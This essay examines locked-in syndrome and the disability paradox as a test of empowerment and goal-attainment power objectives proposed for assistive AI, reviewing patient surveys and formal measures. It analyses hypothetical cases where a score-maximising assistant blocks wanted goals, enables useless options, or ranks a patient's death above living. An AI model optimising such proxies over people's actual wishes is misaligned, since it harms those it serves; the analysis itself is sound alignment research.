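# Locked-in syndrome and the disability paradox as a test of capacity-based measures of value

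## Locked-in syndrome, the disability paradox and the question they raise

People with locked-in syndrome lose the ability to speak and move their limbs but stay conscious. In its classic form, only blinking and up-and-down eye movement remain. People with the syndrome can do very little for themselves, yet many of those who answer questionnaires report that their lives are going reasonably well. People with other serious disabilities often report the same, while outsiders tend to expect the opposite. This mismatch is called the disability paradox.

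The paradox also matters for artificial intelligence. Several researchers have proposed AI systems that aim to increase how much people can do or bring about. A person who can only blink would score near the bottom on such a measure. If that person is doing well, the score is a poor guide to how well they are doing. How much this damages the proposals depends on what the AI uses the score for.

### The condition

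The neurologists Fred Plum and Jerome Posner introduced the term in 1966, and clinicians now sort cases by how much movement survives. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), a review of 13 studies, describes three forms. Patients with the classic form can still blink and move their eyes vertically. Those with the incomplete form keep some further voluntary movement, usually in the fingers or toes, according to *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation*. In the total form, or complete locked-in state, patients lose eye movement as well. Doctors then need an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to establish that the patient is conscious, and the patient can communicate only through a device that reads signals from the brain.

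Locked-in syndrome usually results from damage to the ventral pons, the front part of the brainstem, where nerve tracts run from the brain towards the muscles. Stroke causes most of this damage, and other cases result from head injuries, tumours and infections. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, leads to the same state over several years. This difference matters when reading the surveys, because stroke patients wake up locked in, whereas ALS patients can anticipate it and may go on to lose control of their eyes too. Eight of the 13 studies that Yoshiki and colleagues reviewed dealt mainly with stroke patients, and two with ALS. Samples are small because the condition is rare. The same review cites a Dutch figure of 0.7 classic cases per 10,000 nursing-home residents, which may be low, since some patients live at home and others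 die after a decision to end treatment or life.

Patients with locked-in syndrome are conscious by definition, but their thinking can be impaired. Voity, Lopez and colleagues (2024) report in *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* that patients tend to recover comprehension, visual recognition and short-term memory, but many still have some trouble with complex sentences, mental arithmetic, working memory and problem solving. According to Science Norway's *Patients with locked-in syndrome are completely paralysed but conscious*, 80 per cent of a Norwegian group of 51 patients also had damage outside the brainstem.

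Communication starts with a reliable signal. Frank Becker, a senior consultant at the Norwegian hospital that treats these patients, told Science Norway that staff there prefer eye movements to blinks, because a blink may mean only that the patient has dry eyes. Staff and patient agree, for example, that looking up means "yes", and staff can then ask questions. With a letter board, the patient can spell words by looking at letters. An eye tracker, a camera system that follows the gaze across a computer screen, lets the patient type and produce synthetic speech, and brain–computer interfaces require no muscle movement at all. *Multidisciplinary rehabilitation and eye tracker-assisted communication in locked-in syndrome* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a 59-year-old man who, four months after his stroke, could only blink yes or no. After three months of training with an eye tracker,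 he was writing short messages on WeChat.

When the cause is a stroke or other vascular damage, 87 per cent of patients die within the first four months, according to earlier work cited in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau and colleagues, 2015). Those who reach a stable condition can live for decades. *Impairment, activity, participation, life satisfaction, and survival in persons with locked-in syndrome* (Doble and colleagues, 2003) reports on 29 stable patients, whose survival rate was 83 per cent at both five and ten years and 40 per cent at twenty. Eleven of the survivors left home at least once a month. Only one patient took part in the telephone interviews in person, and carers answered for the other eleven. Of the 51 Norwegian patients, 23 regained enough movement or speech that doctors no longer classed them as locked in, in some cases years after the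 injury, although only three recovered fully.

So the ratings come mostly from long-term survivors with a settled way of communicating. Their situation differs from that of patients in the first weeks after a stroke and of people in the complete locked-in state, whom nobody can question without a brain-computer interface.

### The disability paradox

In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) asked why so many people whose disabilities are severe and lasting say that they live well, when most outsiders would not want to live as they do. They conducted semi-structured interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent reported a good or excellent quality of life.

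That modest majority is enough to refute the view that a good life with a serious disability is a rare exception, though nearly half of the respondents reported something worse. Albrecht and Devlieger concluded from the interviews that quality of life depends on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relationships with the people and surroundings in one's life. The same two things separated respondents who were doing well from those who were doing badly. Neither is a count of what a person can do, although both may still depend on abilities. It is hard, for example, to keep up a friendship with no means of communicating.

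The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) describes a 2023 review by the philosopher Avram Hiller, who found that in most studies disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than non-disabled people rate theirs, and much lower for certain disabilities. He also found strong support for the view that most people with disabilities lead good lives. Disability scholars sometimes overstate the finding by citing this literature as showing that disabled people rate their lives about as highly as everyone else. The paradox is the gap between how disabled people rate their lives and how others expect them to, so it can exist even if disability lowers well-being.

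Tom Koch, a writer on medical ethics, replied to Albrecht and Devlieger in 2000 that the paradox was an illusion. He set out his reasoning again in *Quality of Life and the Problem with QALY Researchers* (Koch 2005), which criticises two later papers on how patients and the public rate health. He objects to a standard method in which researchers describe a physical condition to healthy people and ask them how good life would be in it. Koch argues that this method treats the condition as a predictor of the quality of the whole life, when that quality also depends on age, work, family, income, social support and whether the kerbs have ramps. The method also relies on people who have no experience of living with the condition, so sighted people asked about blindness imagine losing their sight. For Koch, learning to live with "difference" (he rejects the word "disability") is as hard to understand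 from outside as a successful twenty-year marriage is for a teenager who has just started dating.

If Koch is right, the reports of disabled people are unsurprising and only the outsiders' expectation needs explaining. Koch's argument is a good reason not to let that expectation overrule the reports, but it leaves open whether people would be better off with the lost function restored. The physician Peter Ubel, whose work Koch was criticising, addressed that question in *Thoughts on Koch's Postulates* (Ubel 2005). He accepts that people with chronic illness and disability are largely happy, and recalls that when he presented the evidence to colleagues, one congratulated him on showing "just how deep these people's denial runs". But he also reports that most of his patients, however they are faring, are clear that they want his help in improving their health and function. Ubel thinks both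 facts are real and that the combination deserves study.

### Two ways of scoring a life

The dispute concerns two kinds of measure. A capacity-based measure is any score of a person's situation computed from what they could do or bring about, without using their own rating of it. A self-assessment is a person's overall rating of how their own life is going.

Suppose a man moves from the centre of a large city to an island with one ferry a day. In the city he could go to any of a hundred restaurants, see a film or catch a night train. On the island he can walk, read or visit a neighbour. His capacity-based score drops sharply the day he moves, and it can be worked out without speaking to him. A self-assessment requires asking him. He may well say he has never been happier, or he may say he is miserable, but his capacity-based score is the same in both cases.

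Self-assessments also have problems, even if the capacity-based measure looks worse when the comparison is framed this way. Ubel reports that people with Parkinson's disease rated their well-being differently depending on whether researchers approached them as patients or as members of the general public. An AI system faces a harder version of the problem, because it often has to act without a rating and could not work out which option to choose from a rating of life as a whole.

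AI researchers have usually designed assistants to infer what a person wants from what the person does, and then help. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) argue that this goes wrong when people act against their own goals, do not know them, or change them. They suggest that the AI instead increase the person's influence over the world, and compare it to a good parent, who puts a child in a position to make decisions that matter without picking the outcome. Their measure is one of a family called empowerment measures, which express in bits how much a person's actions can affect what happens next.

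*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea in a simple simulation. Heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person on a grid, and an AI helper could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. One version of the helper guessed the destination from the person's movements. When it had only two candidates to consider, one of them correct, the person always arrived, in about 2.6 steps on average. When it had to treat every square as a candidate, the person arrived in only half of the trials. The failures followed a common pattern in which the helper guessed wrong and put a block on the true destination. The person then stood next to the block and waited, so the helper had no further movements to learn from. A second version ignored destinations and moved blocks to increase the number of places the person could reach. With this version, the person always arrived but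 took 4.8 steps.

The result suggests that guessing a person's goal is faster when the possible goals are few and known, and that increasing their options is safer otherwise. Someone who can only blink gives an AI unusually little behaviour to learn from, which makes the case for increasing options look stronger, but unlike the simulated person, they can usually answer a question.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go furthest. They design an objective around people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Their working hypothesis is that an AI can be both safe and useful without forming any beliefs about anyone's actual goals. They argue that those goals change and that observers cannot reliably identify them. They were inspired by the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which is to judge a person's situation by what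 the person is able to do and be. They also mention a compromise, in which the AI starts out ignorant and gradually gives more weight to the goals a person turns out to have.

### Three claims

Objections to such proposals often run together three different claims.

The **level claim** is that a person with far fewer options is far worse off. On this view the islander's life got much worse when he moved, and the life of a person with locked-in syndrome is among the worst there are. A related but weaker argument, which philosophers call the Restricted Options Argument, holds that disability reduces options and that having fewer options is bad for a person, so disability is likely to be bad for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives several replies. One is that it is unclear how to count options, since the same drinks menu offers two choices (water or something sweet) or six, depending on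 how finely one divides it. Another is that most people have far more routes to friendship, knowledge and pleasure than they need, so losing many of them may do little harm. This last reply is harder to apply to locked-in syndrome, which removes most of the surplus. If people with the syndrome still report good lives, that is evidence against the level claim in a case where it should be strongest.

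The **gain claim** is that adding options makes a person better off. A second daily ferry would be good for the islander. Ubel's own experience shows how this can be true even when the level claim is false. He had played the piano for some thirty years when an injury to both arms stopped him for six to nine months. He read and listened to music, and he writes that his life was by any measure as good as ever. Then his hands healed and he went back to practising with new passion, and he has no doubt that learning a Liszt sonata improved his life. One doctor's recollection is thin evidence, but it is coherent and matches what many of his patients seem to want.

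The **choice claim** is that an AI serves a person well by choosing whatever raises that person's option score. This is a stronger claim than the gain claim. The second ferry would raise the islander's score a little, but moving him back to the city would raise it much more, so an AI that followed the score would move him. Myers and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that increasing a person's influence also helps the person get what they want. One assumption is that the person's wants are spread evenly over everything that could happen. The guarantee is an average over all those possible wants, so it may not hold for the islander, who wants particular things.

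Evidence against one of these claims need not count against the others. An AI might have to decide whether to arrange an eye tracker for a patient who can only blink. The option score is higher with the device, and the patient very probably wants it. The AI would therefore decide correctly even if the score also wrongly implied that the patient's present life was hardly worth having. An AI choosing among possible futures for one person needs to compare those futures with each other, and an error about how well off the person is today may not affect that comparison.

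The level claim still matters when the AI has to divide its help among several people. Heitzig and Potham deliberately give the greatest weight to whoever has the least power, so the patient's low score would direct help to the patient and away from someone who has more options but may be far unhappier. A survey in which locked-in patients report good lives is therefore directly relevant to the level claim. It provides almost no evidence on the gain claim, which depends on what happens to people when they regain a lost ability, or on the choice claim, which is best tested by cases where one option scores higher but the person asks for another.

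## What formal measures compute for a person who can only blink

The AI proposals rely on two scores, empowerment and goal-attainment power. The second combines the chances that a person would reach each of many possible goals. For someone who can only blink, how low either score falls depends largely on choices the designer makes before looking at any patient. An assistive device that does well on one score can do badly on the other.

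### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single measure of how good a situation is for any animal or robot. A bacterium does better with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money. They argued that each of these gives its owner more options. Counting the available actions would measure this crudely, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results at different times. They therefore treated acting as a kind of communication, in which the actions are the signal sent and what the agent senses some time later is the signal received.

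The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a horizon of n time steps and list every sequence of n actions open to the agent.
2. For each sequence, work out the probability of each state that the agent's senses could be in at the end.
3. Imagine that the agent picks among the sequences at random, with some set of frequencies. Work out the mutual information between sequence and final state, which is the number of bits by which seeing the final state reduces an observer's uncertainty about the sequence.
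4. Find the frequencies that make this number as large as possible. That maximum is the agent's empowerment.

Empowerment is E = max M(A; S), where A is the action sequence, S is the final state, M is mutual information and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions of A. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel from A to S. If every action has a fully predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent could end up in, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes.

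Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, calculate an agent's empowerment in a small maze. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. One side holds the cheese and the other gives a shock, and the agent cannot leave the side it enters. Before visiting the cue, it expects the same even odds from left and right, so these count as one action and visiting the cue as a second. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Once it has gone left or right, nothing it does changes what it sees, and its empowerment is 0. If it visits the cue first, all three moves then have different and predictable results, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Learning where the cheese is raises the agent's empowerment by 0.585 bits with no change to its body.

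The same arithmetic applies to a patient, here with illustrative figures. Suppose a nurse asks a yes/no question, the patient answers by blinking or not blinking, and the nurse misreads one answer in ten, equally often in each direction. The nurse starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After the answer, the 10 per cent chance of a misreading leaves 0.47 bits, so the answer has carried about 0.53 bits. A faultless eye-tracking keyboard with 30 keys carries log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, per selection. A dead person has no actions and scores 0, as does a person in the complete locked-in state who has no brain interface.

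The information each question yields depends on the type of error as well as the error rate. If the nurse missed one answer in ten but knew which ones she had missed, each question would yield 0.9 bits on average, because she would never act on a wrong answer.

These channels end at the nurse or the keyboard. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) distinguish a human's own empowerment, which runs from the human's actions to their own senses, from "transfer empowerment", which runs from those actions to a robot's sensors. The blink raises the patient's own empowerment only if the nurse acts on it and the patient notices, for example by hearing the radio come on.

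Salge and Polani proposed that a robot should choose its actions partly to keep the human's empowerment high. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot following the score would stand there. Salge and Polani treat this principle as secondary to the robot's job and do not offer it as a complete ethics for robots. They also cite a control-task study in which people associated low empowerment with frustration. That finding fits the idea that losing control feels bad, but half an hour of frustration at a computer is very different from years of living with paralysis.

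### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham object that a channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals. Their own measure has two layers.

The lower layer is a capability, C, for each possible goal. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the radio is on. If the goal already holds, C is 1. If it does not, and the situation can still develop, C is its average value at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. The average depends on how the person would act if pursuing that goal, and on what other people and the AI would do. C is therefore the probability that the person would reach the goal, discounted for delay.

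The upper layer combines the capabilities into the person's individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals on the list. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a set of axioms. One is that adding a goal the person cannot reach should leave the score unchanged. Another is that reliable control should count for more than unreliable control, which requires the exponent ζ (zeta) to be greater than 1. With ζ = 2, the value they recommend, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2 and a score of 1 bit. A person with four goals and an even chance of reaching whichever one they pursue has a sum of 4 × (½)² = 1 and a score of 0.

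A radio with four stations can illustrate Heitzig and Potham's argument for setting ζ to 2. A listener who can always get the station they want scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the radio plays the same station whatever the listener does, the score is 0. If it picks a station at random, each goal has a one-in-four chance, and the score is (1 − ζ) × 2. Heitzig and Potham describe the person in this last case as powerless and "nature" as all-powerful. They think this case should score −2 bits, the opposite of full control, which happens only when ζ is 2.

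In another illustrative example, which ignores delay, one patient can reach 4 goals by blinking and a second can reach 32 with an eye tracker, with a 90 per cent chance of success for each goal. The first patient's score is log₂(4 × 0.81) = 1.70 bits and the second's is log₂(32 × 0.81) = 4.70 bits. The scores differ by 3 bits because the second patient can reach eight times as many goals.

Suppose, however, that both patients only ever want the same four things. If the designer lists only those, both score 1.70. The whole gap between their earlier scores comes from 28 goals that neither patient holds, so the extra bits measure how well a patient would cope if they wanted something else. Heitzig and Potham include such goals intentionally, since their AI is not meant to guess anyone's goals. The assumption also understates the benefit of an eye tracker, which lets a patient write freely, because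 most people want to say more than four things.

Unlike empowerment, Heitzig and Potham's score takes human error into account, which is an advantage for assistive devices. They point out that a robot maximising empowerment would offer as many options as it could, while theirs would stop before the person was overwhelmed. It may still offer more options than the person would like. Suppose a patient is 20 times as likely to pick the right item on a menu as any particular wrong one. With 4 items, the patient gets the right one 87 per cent of the time and the score is 1.60 bits. Heitzig and Potham's formula for the best menu size gives about 19 items. At that size the score rises to 2.40 bits, but the patient gets the right item only 53 per cent of the time. For a patient who wants only the original four things, the longer menu is much worse, and a score restricted to those four would fall from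 1.60 to 0.15 bits.

### What the designer decides

A longer horizon can nearly remove the difference between two patients' scores. Suppose a carer is willing to do any one of sixteen things, and the score depends on which one the carer does. A patient with an eye tracker can pick one with a single key press, for log₂ 16 = 4 bits. With a one-minute horizon, a patient who blinks might answer four yes/no questions, and with one answer in ten misread, these carry 2.1 bits, about half the other patient's score. If the horizon is a whole morning, the carer can repeat each question until there is almost no doubt about the answer, and the blinking patient also scores close to 4 bits.

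The designer must also decide which differences between states count. Klyubin and colleagues point out that turning a page with the left hand or the right gives the same outcome if only the visible page matters, but different outcomes if the feeling in each hand matters too. They count whatever the agent itself perceives, whether or not it is useful. By that rule, a patient who feels each blink has a full bit of control over that sensation, even if every nurse misreads it. They also allow the output to include the agent's memory. A person in the complete locked-in state scores 0 because the designer has chosen not to count deliberate thoughts as actions. If the designer went further than they do and counted them, that person could score highly, because they can decide what to think about and remember having done so.

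Wilson and colleagues had the same problem with their maze. In the standard software version, the agent also observes its own position, so every move has a distinct result and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. They suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) similarly includes a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future the agent wants to control. Either approach would remove irrelevant bits from a patient's score. But somebody would then have to find out what the patient cares about, and avoiding that step was one of the main attractions of these measures.

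For goal-attainment power, the equivalent decision is how to list the goals. If the designer replaces "listen to the radio" with eight separate stations, the patient with four goals now has eleven and scores 3.16 bits instead of 1.70. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and consider, as one remedy, treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But the number of states depends on how detailed the AI's model of the world is. In their earlier *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they rejected single-state goals partly because such goals behave badly when the model becomes more detailed.

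Carers have a large effect on both scores. In the empowerment calculation, a carer is part of the environment, and a carer's response counts if it arrives within the horizon and the patient perceives it. Heitzig and Potham's C explicitly includes how other people are likely to behave. The patient who scored 1.70 had a carer who carried out every request the carer understood. If the carer carried out only half of those requests, each C would fall from 0.9 to 0.45 and the score would fall to −0.30, with no change in the patient's body. Cutting the number of reachable goals to a quarter would cause the same loss of 2 bits.

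A score that excluded other people's help would describe very few people accurately, because most of what anyone gets done in a day depends on others doing their jobs. If designers count the shops, drivers and electricians that an able-bodied person relies on, they have no good reason to exclude a patient's nurse. There is still a case for leaving carers out, since a power that disappears when the shift changes is fragile.

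The result also depends on whose knowledge the calculation uses. Wilson and colleagues call the control an agent could have in principle "objective" empowerment, and the control it believes it has "subjective" empowerment. A newly paralysed patient who does not yet know that staff will read an upward glance as "yes" could have a positive objective score and a subjective score of 0. They also distinguish potential from actual empowerment. A footballer with the ball could send it in many directions, but in front of an open goal will choose only one, so the footballer's actual empowerment is small. Similarly, a patient who asks for the same piece of music every evening has very little actual empowerment over the music, however good the equipment. This is why the AI proposals use potential empowerment, and why their scores include so many things that people would never choose.

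### Influence over things nobody wants

A score that includes unwanted options can lead an assistant to pursue them at the expense of wanted ones. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved that this can happen. They connect the two scores through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. The result is a chain of bounds:

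minimum set by goal-attainment power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actual behaviour ≤ empowerment

If a person usually reaches whichever goal they pursue, and no outcome satisfies two goals at once, an observer can usually tell the goal from the outcome. High goal-attainment power therefore guarantees that events reveal a certain amount about the goal. A goal can affect the world only through what the person does, so events cannot reveal more about the goal than the information the person's behaviour carries into them. Empowerment is the most information any behaviour could carry into events, so the person's actual behaviour cannot carry more than that.

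High goal-attainment power ensures that empowerment is reasonably high, but high empowerment does not ensure high goal-attainment power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a person who has four possible goals and three time steps. One robot lets the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals, and blocks the goals themselves. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories and an empowerment of 9 bits. The other robot freezes the switches and helps with the goals. The person can then reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none, which makes 13 histories and an empowerment of 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment would therefore enable the switches and block the goals. The gap in empowerment grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases.

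For a patient, the switchboard might be a screen of coloured lights that respond perfectly to eye movements, when the patient wants to ask for a drink. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed the case to show that maximising empowerment is not guaranteed to help. Nobody would build such a screen deliberately, and the case does not show how often a real assistant would go wrong. The more favourable theorem of Myers and colleagues assumes that wants are evenly spread, so that a patient would be as likely to want a particular pattern of lights as a drink.

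In their other example, two interfaces respond equally well to a person with two possible goals, but one has its outputs swapped. The person gets what they want 90 per cent of the time with the first interface and never with the swapped one. An observer who knows about the swap can learn 0.9 bits about the person's goal from either interface. On a hospital ward, a nurse who takes "yes" for "no" creates the same situation. Swapping the labels on the outcomes does not change a channel's capacity either, so the patient's empowerment stays the same. Their goal-attainment power collapses, at least until they realise what is happening and start answering the wrong way round.

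Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated situations where every outcome was a possible goal and no outputs were swapped. Rankings by empowerment and by the minimum that goal-attainment power guarantees correlated at 0.58 on average. So even without the two problems described above, the measures are related but far from interchangeable. The researchers do not claim that any of the measures alone is a safe objective for an AI.

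### Counting options and valuing flexibility

Economists met a version of this problem decades earlier, when they tried to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) starts from three axioms. Any two sets with only one option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which set offers more freedom. Each axiom sounds reasonable, but the only rule that satisfies all three is to count the options, which Pattanaik and Xu themselves call naive.

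When everything is perfectly reliable, both AI scores reduce to the same counting rule. Empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results, and goal-attainment power is the logarithm of the number of reachable goals. Both therefore share the awkward consequence of the first axiom, that a patient whose only possible day is a comfortable one with family has exactly as much freedom as a patient whose only possible day is one of untreated pain. That may be correct about freedom, but it would be absurd as a claim about how well the two patients are doing.

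The economist David Kreps took a different approach in 1979. He considered a person who chooses a menu today and an item from it tomorrow, unsure what they will want then. He assumed that adding items never makes a menu worse, and that if adding certain items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them after the menu has grown in other ways brings none either. Anyone whose choices among menus fit these assumptions behaves as if they imagined each taste they might have tomorrow, found the best item on the menu for that taste, and added up the values.

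On Kreps's account, an extra option has value only if the person might come to want it more than everything else available. If we now assume that the two patients' attempts always succeed, counting options puts the one who can reach 32 things far ahead of the one who can reach 4. On Kreps's account, a patient who is certain to want one of the original four gains nothing from the other 28. If there is a 5 per cent chance of wanting one of the others, and getting what one wants is worth 1 and not getting it is worth 0, the short menu is worth 0.95 and the long one is worth 1. This small difference would be larger if the patient's wishes were harder to predict, or if the missing item were something important, such as a way to report pain.

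In lecture slides on freedom rankings, Ryan (2012) similarly distinguishes results that justify a simple rule, such as counting, from results that show a ranking is equivalent to some underlying structure, such as a utility function. An AI designer can count options using only a model of the world, but to value flexibility in Kreps's way, they also need to know what this person might want and how much it would matter to them.

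### Which measures need the level claim

The level claim, that a person with far fewer options is far worse off, follows from these formulas only if we add the assumption that the number tracks how well the person is doing. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, come closest to adding it. They say that empowerment remains comparable even if an agent's body changes completely, which would allow a direct comparison between a paralysed person and an athlete. They write that "vanishing empowerment is equivalent to the agent's death". They also expect that, if people judge their situations by something like empowerment, the states people prefer will tend to have high scores. Together, these statements put a person with locked-in syndrome close to the bottom of the scale and predict that such a person would rate their life similarly low.

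Salge and colleagues present these ideas as hypotheses without conclusive support. They say that more options are preferable when everything else is equal, and they are mainly interested in survival and reproduction, which are different from happiness. Even so, surveys of locked-in patients can test the prediction about which states people prefer.

An assistant that serves one person needs much less, because it only compares that person's possible futures. Subtracting 3 bits from the score of every future would not change what the robot beside the laser beam does. The same is true of Heitzig and Potham's objective when only one person is involved, because their axioms require that reducing all capabilities by the same proportion leave the ranking of situations unchanged. Such an assistant still depends on the gain claim and the choice claim.

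To divide its help among several people, the AI has to compare their scores, and Heitzig and Potham designed their capabilities to be comparable across people. Their priority for the least powerful amounts to the level claim if the reason for it is that less power means a worse life. Pattanaik and Xu's ranking cannot support the level claim by itself, because it orders sets of options without measuring how far apart they are or how they affect anyone's well-being. Kreps's values come from one person's choices among menus, so they provide no basis for comparing that person with anyone else.

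In a single-person choice, the level of empowerment matters only when one of the possible futures is death. A person in the complete locked-in state who has no brain interface, and no prospect of getting one within the time horizon, has an empowerment of 0 whether they live or die. An AI guided only by that score would have no reason to keep them alive.

Whether goal-attainment power ranks this person's life above death depends on a technical convention about which goals count. Suppose the person's carers choose one of four radio stations at random each day. If only future outcomes count as goals, living scores −2 bits and death, as a single certain outcome, scores 0, so the AI would rank death higher. Heitzig and Potham's main definition avoids this by always including a goal that the present situation already satisfies, which gives about 0.32 bits for living and 0 for death. Ruiz-Serra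 and colleagues leave out that goal for mathematical reasons, and in their version a person who can reach none of the listed goals scores minus infinity.

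## Surveys of locked-in patients

Salge and colleagues expected that people would tend to prefer situations with high empowerment. People with locked-in syndrome are a hard test of that expectation. A few research groups have asked them how their lives are going, and many of the answers are positive. But the samples are small, the two most informative surveys drew on a single French patient association, and a large share of the people the researchers wrote to never answered.

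### The rating scale

Someone who answers by blinking cannot easily complete a long questionnaire, so the main surveys rely on a single rating from the Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment (ACSA), a scale developed by the Belgian physician Jan Bernheim. In the French surveys, patients recalled the worst period of their lives, scored as −5, and the best period before the paralysis, scored as +5. They then rated their present life on this scale. A rating of +3 is four-fifths of the way from worst to best.

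Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, chose this scale because people with severe chronic illness tend to rate themselves against other patients, or "given the circumstances". Tying both ends of the scale to a patient's own memories makes it harder to rate that way. The scale also suits the level claim unusually well, because each patient has to compare a life with very few options to an earlier one with many.

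Both ends of the scale can shift, however. Bruno and colleagues mention evidence that people with paraplegia remember their past as happier than other people do, which would raise the level of well-being that +5 represents and so lower present ratings. A shift in the −5 mark can raise ratings, because the worst period of a patient's life may well be the first weeks of being locked in. Suppose well-being could be measured from 0 to 10, and a man's best period was a 10, his worst before the stroke was a 4 and his life now is a 6. He would rate his life now at about −2. If his first weeks locked in were a 0, they would replace the 4 as his worst period, and he would rate the same life at +1.

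This matters more after a stroke than in ALS. *Naming the Disease and Experiencing the Illness*, ICREA's summary of research with patients from different cultures, reports that stroke patients emerge gradually from almost total captivity, whereas ALS patients become more and more locked in. A stroke patient therefore has a worse locked-in period to look back on, while an ALS patient may not.

### The French survey of 2008

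In January 2008 Bruno and colleagues wrote to 168 people with locked-in syndrome who belonged to the French Association for Locked-in Syndrome (ALIS). Ninety-one replied, but 21 of them left out the ACSA rating and another five skipped other questions the researchers needed, so the analysis covers 65 people. All had been locked in for more than a year after damage to the blood supply of the brainstem, with a median of eight years and a maximum of 28. Nearly two-thirds lived at home.

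Forty-seven of the 65 (72 per cent) rated their lives at 0 or above, and Bruno and colleagues classed them as happy. The other 18 (28 per cent) gave negative ratings. "Happy" is a generous word for a rating of 0, which meant a life halfway between one's worst and best periods. A stricter cut-off would shrink the happy group, but its median was +3, so at least 24 people would remain even with a cut-off of +3. The median in the unhappy group was −4, so at least half of those 18 people rated their present lives close to the worst they had known.

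On an index of how far a person has returned to normal living, 51 per cent of the same patients reported severe restrictions and the rest reported mild to moderate ones. Only 21 per cent spent most of the day on activities they considered important, although 82 per cent were comfortable with their personal relationships. Patients who merely wanted to sound cheerful would probably have answered these questions more positively too.

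When Bruno and colleagues analysed the possible factors together, a longer time locked in, the absence of anxiety and the recovery of some speech distinguished happy patients from unhappy ones. Religion, income, education, having a partner and living at home did not. Anxiety was common; Yoshiki and colleagues report that it was moderate in 54 per cent of patients and extreme in 13 per cent. Unhappy patients were also more often dissatisfied with their recreation and how they got around in the community.

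The factors the researchers measured, including anxiety, which is not a capacity, together explained only 38 per cent of the variation in ratings. The researchers suggest that personality, which they did not measure, might account for some of the rest. Everyone in the sample had severe paralysis or had recovered only partly from it. Differences in ability within such a group may explain little of the variation in ratings even if the gap in ability between the group and able-bodied people has a large effect, so the figure does not prove that abilities matter little to well-being.

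Bruno and colleagues give two possible explanations for the link with time. Patients may gradually adapt by giving up needs and values from their earlier life. Or unhappy patients may die sooner, because they are more prone to complications, because doctors treat those complications less vigorously, or because more of them decide to end treatment. The long-term survivors would then be a happier group even if nobody's life had improved. The evidence for the link is also weaker than the 2008 survey suggests. Of the four studies in Yoshiki and colleagues' review that tested for it, two found no link.

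### The same association six years on

For *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Rousseau and colleagues sent questionnaires to 197 patients in 2007, using contact details from ALIS, and 67 replied. They wrote to those 67 again in 2013, and 39 replied.

In 2007, 46 patients gave an ACSA rating. The median was 1.5, and a quarter gave ratings of −3 or below. In 2013 the median was 3, but the patients were only partly the same. Among the 30 who gave a rating both times, eleven ratings rose, ten stayed the same and nine fell, with no statistically significant change overall.

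Of the 67 people who replied in 2007, 30 had ratings from both years that could be compared. Twenty-one of them held steady or improved and nine declined, which Rousseau and colleagues report as 70 per cent "stable or improved". A patient who rated life at −4 in both years would count as stable, so the figure does not mean that 70 per cent were doing well. It also leaves out the other 37 people, two of whom had died by 2013.

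The two French surveys also cannot count as independent confirmation of each other. Both teams approached members of the same association within about a year, and Bruno and colleagues collected their questionnaires anonymously. Some people may have filled in both, so adding the 65 ratings from one to the 46 from the other could count them twice.

The second survey also examined how ratings relate to physical decline. By 2013, 11 of the 39 patients had developed chronic pain or come to need a feeding tube, a breathing tube or a urinary catheter. Their average rating was 0.8, compared with 1.6 for the others. In groups this small, chance could easily produce that difference, but a real one cannot be ruled out. Ratings showed no relation to the form or cause of the syndrome.

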